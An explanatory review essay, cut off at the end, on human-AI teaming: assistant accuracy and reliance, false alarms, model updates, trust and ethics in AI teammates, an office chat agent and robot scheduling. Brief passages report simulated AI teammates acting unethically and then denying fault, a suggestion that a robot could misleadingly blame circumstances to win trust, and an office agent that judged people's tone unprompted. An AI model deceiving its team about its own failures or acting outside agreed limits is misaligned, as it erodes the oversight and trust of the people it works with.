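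Recruiters knew which assistant they had. Those with the 85 percent version read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes" on close calls. Those with the 75 percent version read that it had performed "well" and made "some mistakes" on close calls. Both descriptions included the accuracy figure. Recruiters then practised on 12 applications with feedback, eight of them with the assistant. The results come from the 32 applications that followed, which had no feedback, and from the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check:

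| | No AI | 75% assistant | 85% assistant | Near-perfect assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Time per application | 20.2 s | 30.2 s | 18.8 s | 18.8 s |

The more accurate of the two imperfect assistants did not lead to better decisions, and the evidence that it led to worse ones is weak. The one-point gap in right decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The gap in the weighted score, which gives most credit for decisions that are both right and confident, is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

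The difference in time is much clearer, but it doesn't quite match the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85 percent assistant spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75 percent assistant spent 50 percent longer. So the difference arose because the weaker assistant made people work harder, not because the stronger one made them work noticeably less. The number of sections they opened in each application hardly differed between the groups.

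The averages also allow a rough estimate of hit rates and correct rejection rates, which Dell'Acqua does not report. Recruiters with the 85 percent assistant accepted about 78 percent of its right recommendations and rejected about 52 percent of its wrong ones. Recruiters with the 75 percent assistant accepted about 69 percent of its right recommendations and rejected about 95 percent of its wrong ones. The 95 percent estimate is surprisingly high for people who were right only 72 percent of the time alone, and small errors in the averages would shift it by several points. Still, the estimates fit with recruiters examining the weaker assistant's advice more closely.

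By the same estimate, recruiters with the 85 percent assistant made more errors through under-reliance than through over-reliance. Per 100 applications, they rejected about 18 correct recommendations and accepted about seven wrong ones.

Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the gain from the weaker assistant. They were more inclined to rely on their own judgment, which improved their results when the assistant was often wrong but worsened them when it was almost never wrong. Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may want assistants designed to keep people attentive, even if those assistants are somewhat less accurate.

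### Later evidence on effort

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, instead concludes from the same numbers that recruiters should be taken out of a pure prediction task like this one. Both groups with an imperfect assistant were right about 75 percent of the time, while the better assistant alone would have been right 85 percent of the time, so the recruiters' interventions lowered its accuracy by about ten points. The case for keeping recruiters has to rest on something the experiment left out, such as knowledge the software lacks or applicants who learn to game it.

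Collins also points out that the two descriptions differed in wording as well as in the percentage, so recruiters may have reacted more to "a few mistakes" versus "some mistakes" than to 85% versus 75%. If so, a firm could keep the better assistant and describe it more cautiously. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. Recruiters with the better AI made slightly better decisions than recruiters with no AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Ethan Mollick, whom Collins quotes, however, writes in *Co-Intelligence* that their decisions were worse.

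*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) is the most direct later test of the effort argument. Online participants judged whether statements were true or false, using probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, but the loss was too small to cancel the benefit of the more precise information. Hiding part of the AI's assessment to keep people alert would therefore not have helped. The bigger problem was that participants gave too much weight to their own judgement. On the statements where the AI was most confident, they were less accurate than the AI alone.

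Agarwal and colleagues' study shows that reduced effort need not outweigh better information, but it doesn't replicate the recruiter study. Their participants were not professionals, and they compared statements on which one AI was more or less certain, whereas Dell'Acqua compared people who had different AIs. The hiring experiments in *Better Together* (2025) come closer to Dell'Acqua's setting, but they vary whether recruiters see an AI's interview report, not how accurate the report is.

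People who use AI agents at work also report making less effort, partly on purpose. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked less when they were confident in the AI, short of time or working on something unimportant. Some thought this was a sensible use of their attention, while others noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking.

### How often the system is right

As a rule of thumb, an aid should be right at least 70 percent of the time. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon derived this figure in 2007 by pooling 35 results from 20 studies of diagnostic aids, such as alarms and target detectors. They fitted a line relating an aid's reliability to its effect on people's performance. The line crossed zero at about 70 percent, and below that, people did worse on average with an aid than without one.

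Although people are free to ignore an aid, they often don't, so it can make their performance worse. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the reliability threshold nearer 75 percent and notes that people may keep depending on an aid below it even when they would do better to ignore its advice.

The 70 percent figure is an average over different tasks and shouldn't be used as a pass mark. Someone who is right 95 percent of the time alone has little use for an aid that is right 80 percent of the time, unless it saves effort or catches errors they miss. Someone who is guessing may gain from one that is right 65 percent of the time. Both of Dell'Acqua's imperfect assistants were above the 70 percent threshold, and neither group of recruiters who used them did worse than the recruiters without AI.

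Higher accuracy does not always change what people do, either. *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding* (Lehman, 2019) found that people in a simulated surveillance task trusted a more reliable system more but did not hand tasks over to it more often. They preferred to keep control even when this made them run out of time. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021), 22 military drone operators used a target detector that was 90 or 70 percent accurate, and there was no clear difference even in how much they trusted it. The sample was small, but a 20-point difference in accuracy was evidently not obvious to people busy with a realistic mission.

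### Misses and false alarms

A single accuracy figure is especially misleading for alarms, because most of the time nothing is wrong. Suppose that a machine part is faulty in 1 percent of cases. An alarm catches 95 percent of the faults and also sounds in 5 percent of the cases where the part is sound. Among 10,000 parts there are 100 faulty ones, and the alarm sounds for 95 of them. It also sounds for 495 of the 9,900 sound parts. Of the 590 alarms, 95 are real:

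95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

Although this alarm is 95 percent accurate, the operator who answers it finds nothing wrong five times out of six. If faults occurred in 10 percent of cases, about 68 percent of its alerts would be real. An alarm that performs well in a test with many faults can therefore give mostly false alarms in a plant where faults are rare.

The designer can raise the threshold so that the alarm needs stronger evidence before it sounds. The middle row of the next table assumes a detector with the same sensitivity (d′ of about 3.3) and a threshold high enough to reduce false alarms to 1 percent of sound parts:

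| Threshold | Faults caught, of 100 | False alarms, of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are real | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 495 | 16% | 95.0% |
| Higher | 83 | 99 | 46% | 98.8% |
| So high that it never sounds | 0 | 0 | – | 99.0% |

The alarm that never sounds has the highest overall accuracy of the three, but the sensible threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If inspecting a part takes ten minutes, answering an alarm that is real 16 percent of the time is worthwhile whenever an undetected fault would cause more than about an hour of extra work. A designer may reasonably accept many false alarms where a missed fault could kill someone.

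But this calculation assumes that operators keep responding to alarms. In theory, frequent false alarms should only make operators respond less readily when the alarm sounds, and frequent misses should only make them trust it less when it is silent. Experiments by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that misses had only the expected effect, but false alarms had both. Operators who have answered many false alarms apparently begin to doubt the whole system.

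To study this, experimenters have to hold overall reliability constant while changing the kind of error. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) did this with two aids that were both 60 percent reliable, one of which had a low threshold and gave many false alerts. The study also tracked where the pilots looked, because an alarm is meant to free people to watch something else, which it doesn't do if they distrust it.

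### Errors that people see

The same number of errors can also do more or less damage depending on when they occur and how obvious they are. The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes a study of this by Julia Wright and colleagues, which used a small ground robot that travels with an infantry squad. Participants watched simulated squads go through a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but in some runs the robot misunderstood the situation and did the wrong thing.

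Participants who had seen the robot make an error continued to rate it as less reliable, even when it made no more mistakes. Their ratings slowly recovered, but for the rest of the session they were less confident in those ratings than participants who had never seen an error. They also trusted the robot less. Explaining the robot's underlying logic did not prevent any of these effects, although it raised trust when the robot was collecting or filtering information.

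An error early in a person's use of a system can therefore affect many later decisions. Designers have some control over this. For example, a firm could first introduce an assistant on the kinds of case it handles best. The experiment doesn't show whether an early error does more harm than a late one, because it compared people who had seen an error with people who had not. The participants also didn't have to act on the robot's behaviour, so their lower ratings may not mean lower reliance.

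Earlier research that Wilson and colleagues review suggests that people lose more trust when a system gets something wrong that looks easy to them. Users may forgive a detector for missing a camouflaged vehicle, but it will seem broken if it misses a truck on an open road. AI systems often fail on cases that people find easy, so their users may trust them less than their overall accuracy justifies.

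A visible error can sometimes help. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* had grown careless, then discovered that an AI had given a reference to a made-up article. The participant recalled that this "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to check more. The loss of trust that Wright and colleagues measured would benefit a user who had trusted the system too much.

### Why an update can hurt the team

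People learn from a system's errors which cases they can leave to it. An update can make that knowledge wrong. Suppose that a user and an AI handle 100 cases, 80 of type A and 20 of type B. The old AI gets every A right and every B wrong. The user has noticed this, accepts the AI's answer on every A, and does every B alone with 90 percent accuracy. The developer then releases a new AI that gets 72 of the As and 13 of the Bs right:

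| | AI alone | A cases right (user accepts) | B cases right (user works alone) | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI | 80 | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| New AI | 85 | 72 | 18 | 90 |

The AI's accuracy has risen by five points, but the team's has fallen by eight. The user ignores the AI's answers on B, so its improvement there doesn't help the team. The user accepts its answers on A, so its new errors there become the team's errors. Learning about the update may not help much. If the user is also 90 percent accurate on A, doing the A cases without the AI also gives 72 right answers, and the team stays at 90. To do better, the user would have to find a pattern in the eight new errors. The old AI was the better teammate because its errors were easy to predict.

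*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea with online workers. They played a game in which they decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and having the answer computed earned and cost nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so a player who always accepted its advice would have earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

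Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 percent. For some players, the update only removed errors, so Marvin still failed on small blue squares but no longer on large ones, and their scores improved. For others, the update also introduced errors on new kinds of object. These players scored lower than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80 percent, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin. Their performance then settled, since the new errors followed a pattern they could learn.

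Bansal and colleagues define the *compatibility* of an update as the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. In the example with types A and B, it is 72/80, or 90 percent. Ordinary training does not guarantee high compatibility. When they retrained a simple model for predicting deaths in hospital on 5,000 cases instead of 200, it became better overall but kept only 40 percent of the old model's right answers.

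Their remedy is to add a penalty during training for errors on cases the old model got right. A larger penalty makes the update more compatible but eventually less accurate. In their tests on three datasets, developers could usually gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but the loss grew as they sought more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, whose experience of the old system differs. The gains vary greatly between users.

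### Accuracy where people rely on it

Even without an update, the most accurate system may not be the most useful one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a user who either accepts a recommendation or solves the case alone. A right decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the case costs λ in effort. If the AI's stated confidence p is accurate and the user alone is right with probability a, the two options are worth:

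Accept: p − β(1 − p)

Solve: a − β(1 − a) − λ

The user should accept when the first is at least as large as the second, which is when

p ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

For a user who is always right (a = 1), with β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75 percent confidence. Below it, the user discards the AI's answer, so raising accuracy on those cases improves the AI's test score but not the team's performance. It would be better to make more of the AI's answers both confident and right, even if the AI then did worse on cases that the user solves anyway.

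The practical evidence is mixed. Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the team's expected payoff instead of accuracy. On artificial data designed to illustrate the point, the payoff rose although the model became less accurate. Expected payoff also usually rose on four real datasets about credit, reoffending and hospital deaths, but it is calculated from the model's own confidence figures. The payoff from actual right and wrong answers fell on all four. No people took part, and real users don't follow the acceptance rule exactly. The argument that a more accurate model can be a less useful teammate is sound, but this training method did not reliably produce a better teammate.

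Newer systems show the same gap between accuracy and usefulness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI agents whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one agent's work and 29.6 percent of the other's, which is about a quarter less. A buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed this difference in how much supervision each agent needed.

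### When the team beats its better member

The recruiters did better with an AI than without one, but worse than the better AI would have done alone. This is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

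| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| … when people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| … when the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |
| … in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| … in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 (not significant) |

People usually did better with AI help than alone, but the team usually did worse than the better partner alone. Results differed most by whether the people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. One experiment they included used a similar set-up for several tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people were 81 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 percent accurate,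 the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent.

The drone students fit this pattern too. Alone, they were slightly more accurate than the program, and those who received its recommendations did better than either the program or the students working alone. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) used a ship-detection task in which people alone found the hostile ship only about half the time. A much more accurate aid improved their performance, but they did not improve as much as its advice allowed.

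The comparison with the better partner is demanding because Vaccaro and colleagues identify that partner from the results, while an employer who has to choose in advance may not know which it is. The experiments mostly measured accuracy or quality, so they leave out legal responsibility and the rare disaster that a person might prevent. They also differ so much that the averages are a poor guide to any single case. The creation result is based on only 34 of the 370 effects.

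Explanations and confidence figures made no significant difference to whether the team beat its better member. Raising the AI's accuracy can also move a task from the group where teams gain to the group where they lose. The team may still become more accurate, but it now does worse than the AI would alone. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested more elaborate checking. Its 233 participants checked factual claims, some of them by working through the AI's intermediate steps. This helped when the AI's advice was misleading, but it did not improve performance overall.

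Designers could instead train an AI to do the things people do badly. Alex Moehring, one of Agarwal's co-authors, suggested to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that AI tools should concentrate on information their users are not already looking at. Designers could also divide the cases between the person and the AI, so that only one of them judges each case. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis had fixed such a division in advance, and their average result was positive but far from statistically significant.

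Agarwal and colleagues tested a division of this kind in their fact-checking experiment. The AI decided alone when it was confident, and people decided the rest. This was more accurate than leaving everything to the AI or having people decide every case with its help. Showing people the AI's assessment of the uncertain statements added almost nothing, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the work. The researchers then estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best design would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

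## AI teammates in games and in office chat: what makes a teammate seem trustworthy

A teammate can be accurate and still not deserve trust, because a skilled colleague may break rules to get a job finished or may be working for someone else's benefit. In 1995, the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman divided a person's trustworthiness into three parts. *Ability* is skill at the task. *Integrity* is keeping to principles the other person accepts. *Benevolence* is wishing the other person well, apart from any personal gain.

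Lee and See adapted these ideas to machines in 2004. They based trust in automation on *performance* (what the machine does and how well), *process* (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and *purpose* (what its makers built it to do). The two lists roughly match. For each part, there is something a designer can build into an AI teammate and something a designer can only signal:

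| In a person | In a machine | A designer can build in | A designer can only signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | Accuracy on a kind of task, which tests can measure | Competence at tasks nobody has tested |
| Integrity | Process | Limits on its actions, and a record of what it did | Remorse, or a sense of right and wrong |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Goals and access rules that serve the people on the team | Friendliness, concern or loyalty |

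The parts of trustworthiness can conflict. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) gives the example of a weapons system that holds back when civilians may be nearby. This restraint makes the system more ethical but less reliable at striking targets. Wood doubts that an AI system could be sincere. Programmers can make it give the usual cues of sincerity, but people may see these as just more programming.

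An AI teammate's manners and rank can affect how much people trust it, even though they may have nothing to do with how well the software works. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact and Design of AI Teammate Etiquette*, people trusted an AI teammate more, and thought it performed better, when it followed conventional etiquette. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* found that people trusted human-like teammates more than machine-like ones, and low-ranking teammates more than high-ranking ones. A review of the field, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, warns that social cues can raise people's expectations and so make them more disappointed when the AI makes a mistake.

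### When an AI teammate acts unethically

In an experiment reported in *Towards Ethical AI*, Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2022) examined an autonomous teammate's integrity separately from its results. Forty teams, each with two people and an autonomous teammate, completed three missions in a simulated task. During each mission, the autonomous teammate did something ethical or unethical, then apologised or denied fault. Participants rated how much they trusted the team, the autonomous teammate and each other.

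Teams with an unethical teammate had less trust in both that teammate and the team as a whole. Neither the apology nor the denial restored their trust. Yet these teams scored no worse than the others and finished faster. A manager who looked only at scores and times would have missed the problem and might even have preferred the unethical teammate.

People seem to judge an AI teammate's ethics separately from its ability to do its tasks. In focus groups described in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, participants who had seen a simulated teammate commit ethical violations trusted it less, but still thought they could rely on it to do its tasks. This fits the distinction between performance trust (is it capable and reliable?) and moral trust (is it ethical and sincere?), which Wood takes from the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel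 Ullman. A questionnaire that combines the two kinds of trust into one score would hide the difference.

When a person breaks trust, the best response depends on what went wrong. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* describes earlier experiments by Kim and colleagues, in which participants judged a job candidate who had broken trust. Apologising worked better than denial when the problem was a lack of ability, and denial worked better when it was a lack of integrity. One explanation is that people can improve after a mistake, while admitting to dishonesty confirms a flaw in character.

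By that pattern, denial should have helped the unethical teammate. It may have failed because the participants had better evidence of what their teammate had done than an interviewer has of a candidate's past. The teammate undermined its apology by acting unethically again in the next mission. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) also notes that apologies are supposed to work by encouraging forgiveness, which makes less sense for software than for a person. With only 40 teams, the experiment could also have missed a small repair effect.

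Research on repairing trust in robots has also had mixed results. According to *When Robots Say No* (2025), Esterwood and Robert found that apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to fully restore trust after repeated violations. Bai and Chen tested explanations from a robot that had departed from a person's directions, and found that blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best and blaming a failure of integrity repaired it least. A designer who aimed only for high trust ratings would therefore have a reason to make the robot blame circumstances, even when they were not the cause.

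Trust may recover somewhat with time. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues, 2023) reports a related experiment in which a researcher secretly played the AI teammate. By the third mission, participants' trust in it had returned to its level after the first. But the AI had already acted unethically in the first mission before those ratings, so trust had not returned to what it would have been for an ethical teammate.

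People's expectations of a teammate also affect how much they trust it. Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023) interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots for *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming*. The pilots saw themselves as somewhat like parents to a machine teammate that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its unethical actions and might not trust it less for them. Once they considered it mature, they would probably lose trust in it for the same actions. Before trusting it again, they would want to understand how it processed information, though they worried about whether they could.

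A team can also respond by changing what the machine may do. *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes aiming for enough trust for the situation. If a situation calls for more trust than a robot can or should have, the team gives the robot less autonomy. A team could require an unethical teammate to get approval for the kind of action it had misused, which would work even if people didn't believe its apology.

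### Why people preferred a teammate that explained less

In the drone experiments, fuller displays usually helped people make accurate choices. *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) instead examined people's opinions of an AI teammate that explained itself while they were busy with their own work.

The 44 participants, most of whom had some experience in information technology, each set up small simulated computer networks with an AI teammate. The participant switched on the devices and moved the cables, and the AI configured the software. The AI was actually a researcher following a script. With some participants, the AI asked permission before every action, and with the others it announced each action and went ahead. Everyone did two exercises, one in which the AI showed the commands it was using and explained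 why, and one in which it reported only when it started and finished a task.

Participants rated the AI that explained less higher than the one that explained more, both for trust (an average of 1.96 out of 5, compared with 1.77) and for competence (1.84, compared with 1.67). Both differences were small but statistically significant (p = 0.04 and 0.02). Asking permission made no significant difference to either rating. Explaining more did not significantly improve participants' sense of what the AI was doing or why.

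Someone should repeat this experiment before designers rely on its results. A score of 1 meant strong disagreement with statements such as "the agent was trustworthy", so participants rated even the AI they preferred very poorly. Such low ratings are surprising for a teammate that followed a well-rehearsed script. If the answers had been coded in reverse, the finding would be reversed. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happened, but it calls the more autonomous AI significantly more competent, which its own statistics do not support.

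The trust questionnaire may also explain part of the difference. One of its three questions was whether participants had felt no need to monitor the AI. A window full of commands prompts people to monitor the AI, which could lower the score even if they thought no worse of its ability or honesty.

Hauptman and colleagues suggest that the messages overloaded people trying to do their own part of the job. The task was also simple enough to need little explanation, and only 14 percent of participants asked for more. Constant explanations may even have made the AI seem less independent, as though it wanted help. Another possibility, according to Wood, is that an AI that explains everything will sometimes give an explanation that seems wrong. An AI that explains nothing avoids this, and people may take its silence to mean that they have to judge for themselves.

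Twelve of the participants later joined design sessions about an AI teammate on a university's IT help team. They wanted explanations, including the AI's reasoning and confidence, but thought the amount should depend on what the team needed to know at the time. Hauptman and colleagues drew four factors from the discussions: the AI's confidence, how difficult the task was for the person involved, the risk, and whether people could check the explanation later. For example, a new employee might need a technical term explained, while an expert would find the same explanation irritating.

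This *need-to-know* view fits the experiment well, because the participants were doing an easy, low-risk job in a field that most of them knew, and the explanations arrived while they were working. But the participants gave this view afterwards, about an imagined situation, and the experiment did not vary risk or difficulty. It also did not separate the amount of explanation from its timing. Researchers could separate them by giving one group explanations in the chat and another group the same explanations in a log to read later.

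A log would also provide the fuller written records that participants wanted when the AI acted more independently, so that someone could work out afterwards what had gone wrong. A designer could therefore keep the chat brief and store the explanations in the log.

### An AI agent in the team chat

Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, studied an AI teammate that stayed with its teams, unlike laboratory teammates, which are gone when the session ends. This "Team Agent" joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months. It had its own account, remembered things about its team, and could read the chats and documents that the team let it see. People could call on it, but it also acted unprompted, filing bug reports, arranging meetings or commenting on how people communicated. Its developers had instructed it to be friendly so that people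 would treat it as a teammate.

In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams, deliberately including some who liked the agent and some who didn't. Eleven were software engineers, and their experience with the agent ranged from a week to five months. The agent's developers are among the paper's authors, but the interviewers had no part in building it, and the developers never saw the full interviews. The study shows the range of reactions well, but not how common each one was. It also relies on people's memories, since the researchers did not measure changes in the teams' behaviour.

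The agent's ability was very uneven. It found a bug by a route that one participant thought no human would have tried. It recovered a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved the document. But it also treated old notes as current, left comments about "errors" that were differences between versions, and tagged a vice-president in 16 bug reports. One participant pointed out that people are rarely so good at some things and so bad at others. Colleagues who had seen the agent debug code well could not infer that it would handle a conversation well.

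People also had trouble tracing how the agent worked. When one participant told it to respond less often, it agreed, but the participant couldn't tell where in its memory the change was stored, or whether anything had changed. Another wanted to know the details to learn how best to communicate with it. Some people responded by ignoring the agent, and others by watching everything it did.

Better explanations would have solved only part of this problem. In its chapter on trust, the National Academies committee argues that designers should pair transparency with *directability*, the ability to influence what a teammate does. The participant who wanted fewer messages needed both a way to change the setting and a visible sign that it had changed.

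The agent's private messages about people's tone caused some of the sharpest disagreements. In one chat, the agent took a sarcastic joke literally and sent a private message objecting to the language and mood. A participant from that team was "freaked" out. Another felt a need to be "super positive all the time" to avoid complaints. But an engineering lead who publicly told the agent to stop talking was impressed when it privately asked for such feedback to be given in private, and shared the message with the team. A manager also saw some value in an agent that would point out a manager's bad behaviour when nobody else dared.

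Messages about tone signal benevolence, and the developers intended them to help teams communicate. But the messages also show recipients that software is reading and judging their conversation. Several participants felt watched, even though the agent collected and stored data much as the company's other systems did. The agent's visible presence and comments made them more aware of being observed.

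Some people then moved their conversations elsewhere. One participant described taking sensitive hiring discussions to a chat without the agent, and another used private chats to keep some independence. A third suspected that the whole team was using its main chat less. If so, both the agent and the colleagues left out of the private chats would have been missing information that the agent needed to be useful.

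The agent could also get in the way of people helping each other. One participant found that when the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed someone was dealing with it, and nobody did.

### Who should choose the settings

Some participants evidently did not feel that they had chosen the agent's settings, even though every team member had signed a consent form before it joined. A team administrator chose which folders the agent could read and whom it could message privately, and anyone could tag a message or document to stop the agent from reading it. But one participant could not remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages, and another felt that the agent had been "thrust upon us".

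Qadri and colleagues recommend that teams decide whether to adopt an agent, agree on rules for it, and expand its freedom gradually as it proves reliable. Some teams had already done something similar by giving it only low-stakes jobs inside their own chat, as they might with a new employee. The researchers also want organisations to make clear who is responsible for what the agent does.

Who should decide depends on the setting, so "the team" is too vague an answer. The agent's private messages mainly affect the person who gets them, so each person should be able to turn them off. It makes sense for everyone in a shared chat to agree before the agent can read it, because this affects all of them and anyone who objects can avoid it only by leaving. An administrator can handle routine access to folders, as long as the others can see the choices. The employer should set minimum rules on privacy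 and responsibility, because a junior employee may find it hard to refuse something a manager wants.

Each choice also has drawbacks. To protect privacy, the developers kept what people told the agent in one-to-one chats out of the group chats. One participant complained that this kept the agent from using background information discreetly, as a good project manager would. Others worried instead that something the agent learned in a chat of 20 people might turn up in a chat of 1,500. Even with agreed rules, someone has to settle conflicting instructions. One participant compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people.

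### The case against the word "teammate"

Critics such as Shneiderman trace these troubles to the idea that software can be a colleague. Teams work partly because people care about their reputations, feel shame, and have something to lose, none of which is true of software. A friendly "teammate" encourages people to treat it as if it had these concerns, and may make it less clear which person is answerable for its mistakes. One participant in the office study said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human."

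Calling an AI a "teammate" may also hide a difference in interests. In a 2023 paper, Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson argued that a machine may choose how to reach a goal, but that people always choose the goal itself, and those people may not be the ones working with the machine. An office agent usually belongs to the employer. The label could lead employees to confide in it as they would in a colleague, even though people above them decide its purpose.

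Qadri and colleagues agree that the label can confuse people about responsibility, but they think "tool" is misleading too, because an agent can start a discussion, tag a colleague or object to a joke. A company that treats an agent as a tool may see no need to change how work is organised around it. They propose thinking of agents as a new kind of "non-human organizational actor", which can act within an organisation but has no experiences or personal stakes.

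That reply does not answer Shneiderman's argument, which does not depend on agents being just like older tools. His term "active appliance" already allows for software that acts unprompted. The developers could also have kept the agent's abilities and left out the emojis, jokes and praise. Some participants would have preferred this, but others said its personality helped them trust it and feel connected. Those favourable reactions are weak evidence that the personality was a good idea, because etiquette and human-like features can raise trust without making software better. Comparing the same agent with and without its personality would show how much of the trouble came from its manner and how much from what it did.

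### Relying on an AI as a handler relies on a dog

Wood thinks that people can rely on a system without seeing how it works, just as they trust each other without seeing into one another's minds. Soldiers trust dogs with dangerous jobs, although a dog may disobey or behave unpredictably. After working with a dog for a long time, a handler can often sense when something is wrong. Wood wants people who use opaque AI in war, and perhaps in medicine, to see themselves as handlers.

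Besides a change of vocabulary, the proposal would have handlers work with an AI system while it was still in training, learn about its data, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide when it was safe to use and be responsible for the results. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong and have a say in retraining. People may have no time to read explanations in battle, but extensive testing could show that a system was capable, reliable and suitably restrained even if nobody could explain its individual decisions.

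The National Academies committee similarly notes that transparency may not always be necessary or possible, and mentions teams of people and animals. Wood also allows that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well, but says they could create false confidence and dull the handler's instincts.

Wood acknowledges that AI differs from dogs in several ways. A dog's mistake is usually limited to one dog in one situation, while an error in networked software may appear in many machines at once. AI systems fail because of bad data, programming errors or enemy interference rather than fear or excitement, so handlers would need to learn different warning signs. Attachment is another danger. Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, although such robots are meant to keep soldiers out of danger. One suggested remedy is to keep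 the AI program separate from the machine that carries it, so that the handler still has the teammate if the machine is lost.

Familiarity may increase trust more than it improves prediction, which is a harder problem for the proposal. Wood concedes that pet owners often trust their animals more than an expert would, but do not always predict the animals' behaviour as well as an expert. Wood also concedes that handlers would need some technical knowledge. Developing an intuition for a system takes repeated practice with clear feedback, which is hard to get for rare failures. An update could also invalidate what a handler has learned, as happened to some players in Bansal and colleagues' game.

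The office study gives some reason to doubt that people easily become familiar with an AI teammate. People who had worked with Team Agent for months still struggled to predict it, partly because its strengths and weaknesses did not follow any pattern they knew from human colleagues. Wood could reply that these people were never handlers, since they had not helped train the agent and no single person was in charge of it. A fair test would compare trained handlers with ordinary users of the same opaque system and measure how often each group stepped in before the system made a mistake.

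## Scheduling work on a factory team: who decides, and when that should change

A computer can often make decisions about a team, such as who does which job, faster than a person can, but people may resent taking orders from a machine. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2014), Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues tested whether sharing these decisions would make a factory team both efficient and content.

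### Building a Lego model with a robot

The 24 participants came from around a university campus. Each worked with a robot and one of the researchers, who played a human assistant. Together they built parts of a Lego model from eight kits. Someone had to fetch and inspect each kit before anyone could build it. The people could fetch and build, while the robot could only fetch. The team had two fetching stations, each with room for one worker, and had to finish every kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

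Each participant tried three arrangements, in an order that varied between participants. In one, the participant assigned every job, and in another, the robot did. In the third, the participant chose their own jobs and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. The robot always set the order of the jobs, so no participant controlled the whole schedule.

| Who assigned the jobs | Participant | Shared | Robot |
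|---|---|---|---|
| Planning time | 315 s | 108 s | 30 s |
| Assembly time | 582 s | 564 s | 520 s |
| Total | 897 s | 672 s | 550 s |

The team finished almost six minutes sooner when the robot assigned everything than when the participant did. Faster planning saved 285 of those 347 seconds. Participants planned with pen and paper and did each kind of planning only once, so practice or better software might close much of that gap. But the robot's plans also led to faster assembly, by 62 seconds compared with the participants' plans and 44 seconds compared with the shared plans.

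Participants also preferred the fastest arrangement, although nobody told them their times. They were most willing to work with the robot again when it assigned all the jobs, and least willing when they had to assign the jobs themselves. They did not rate the shared arrangement higher than full robot control on any question.

### Why sharing the decision did not help

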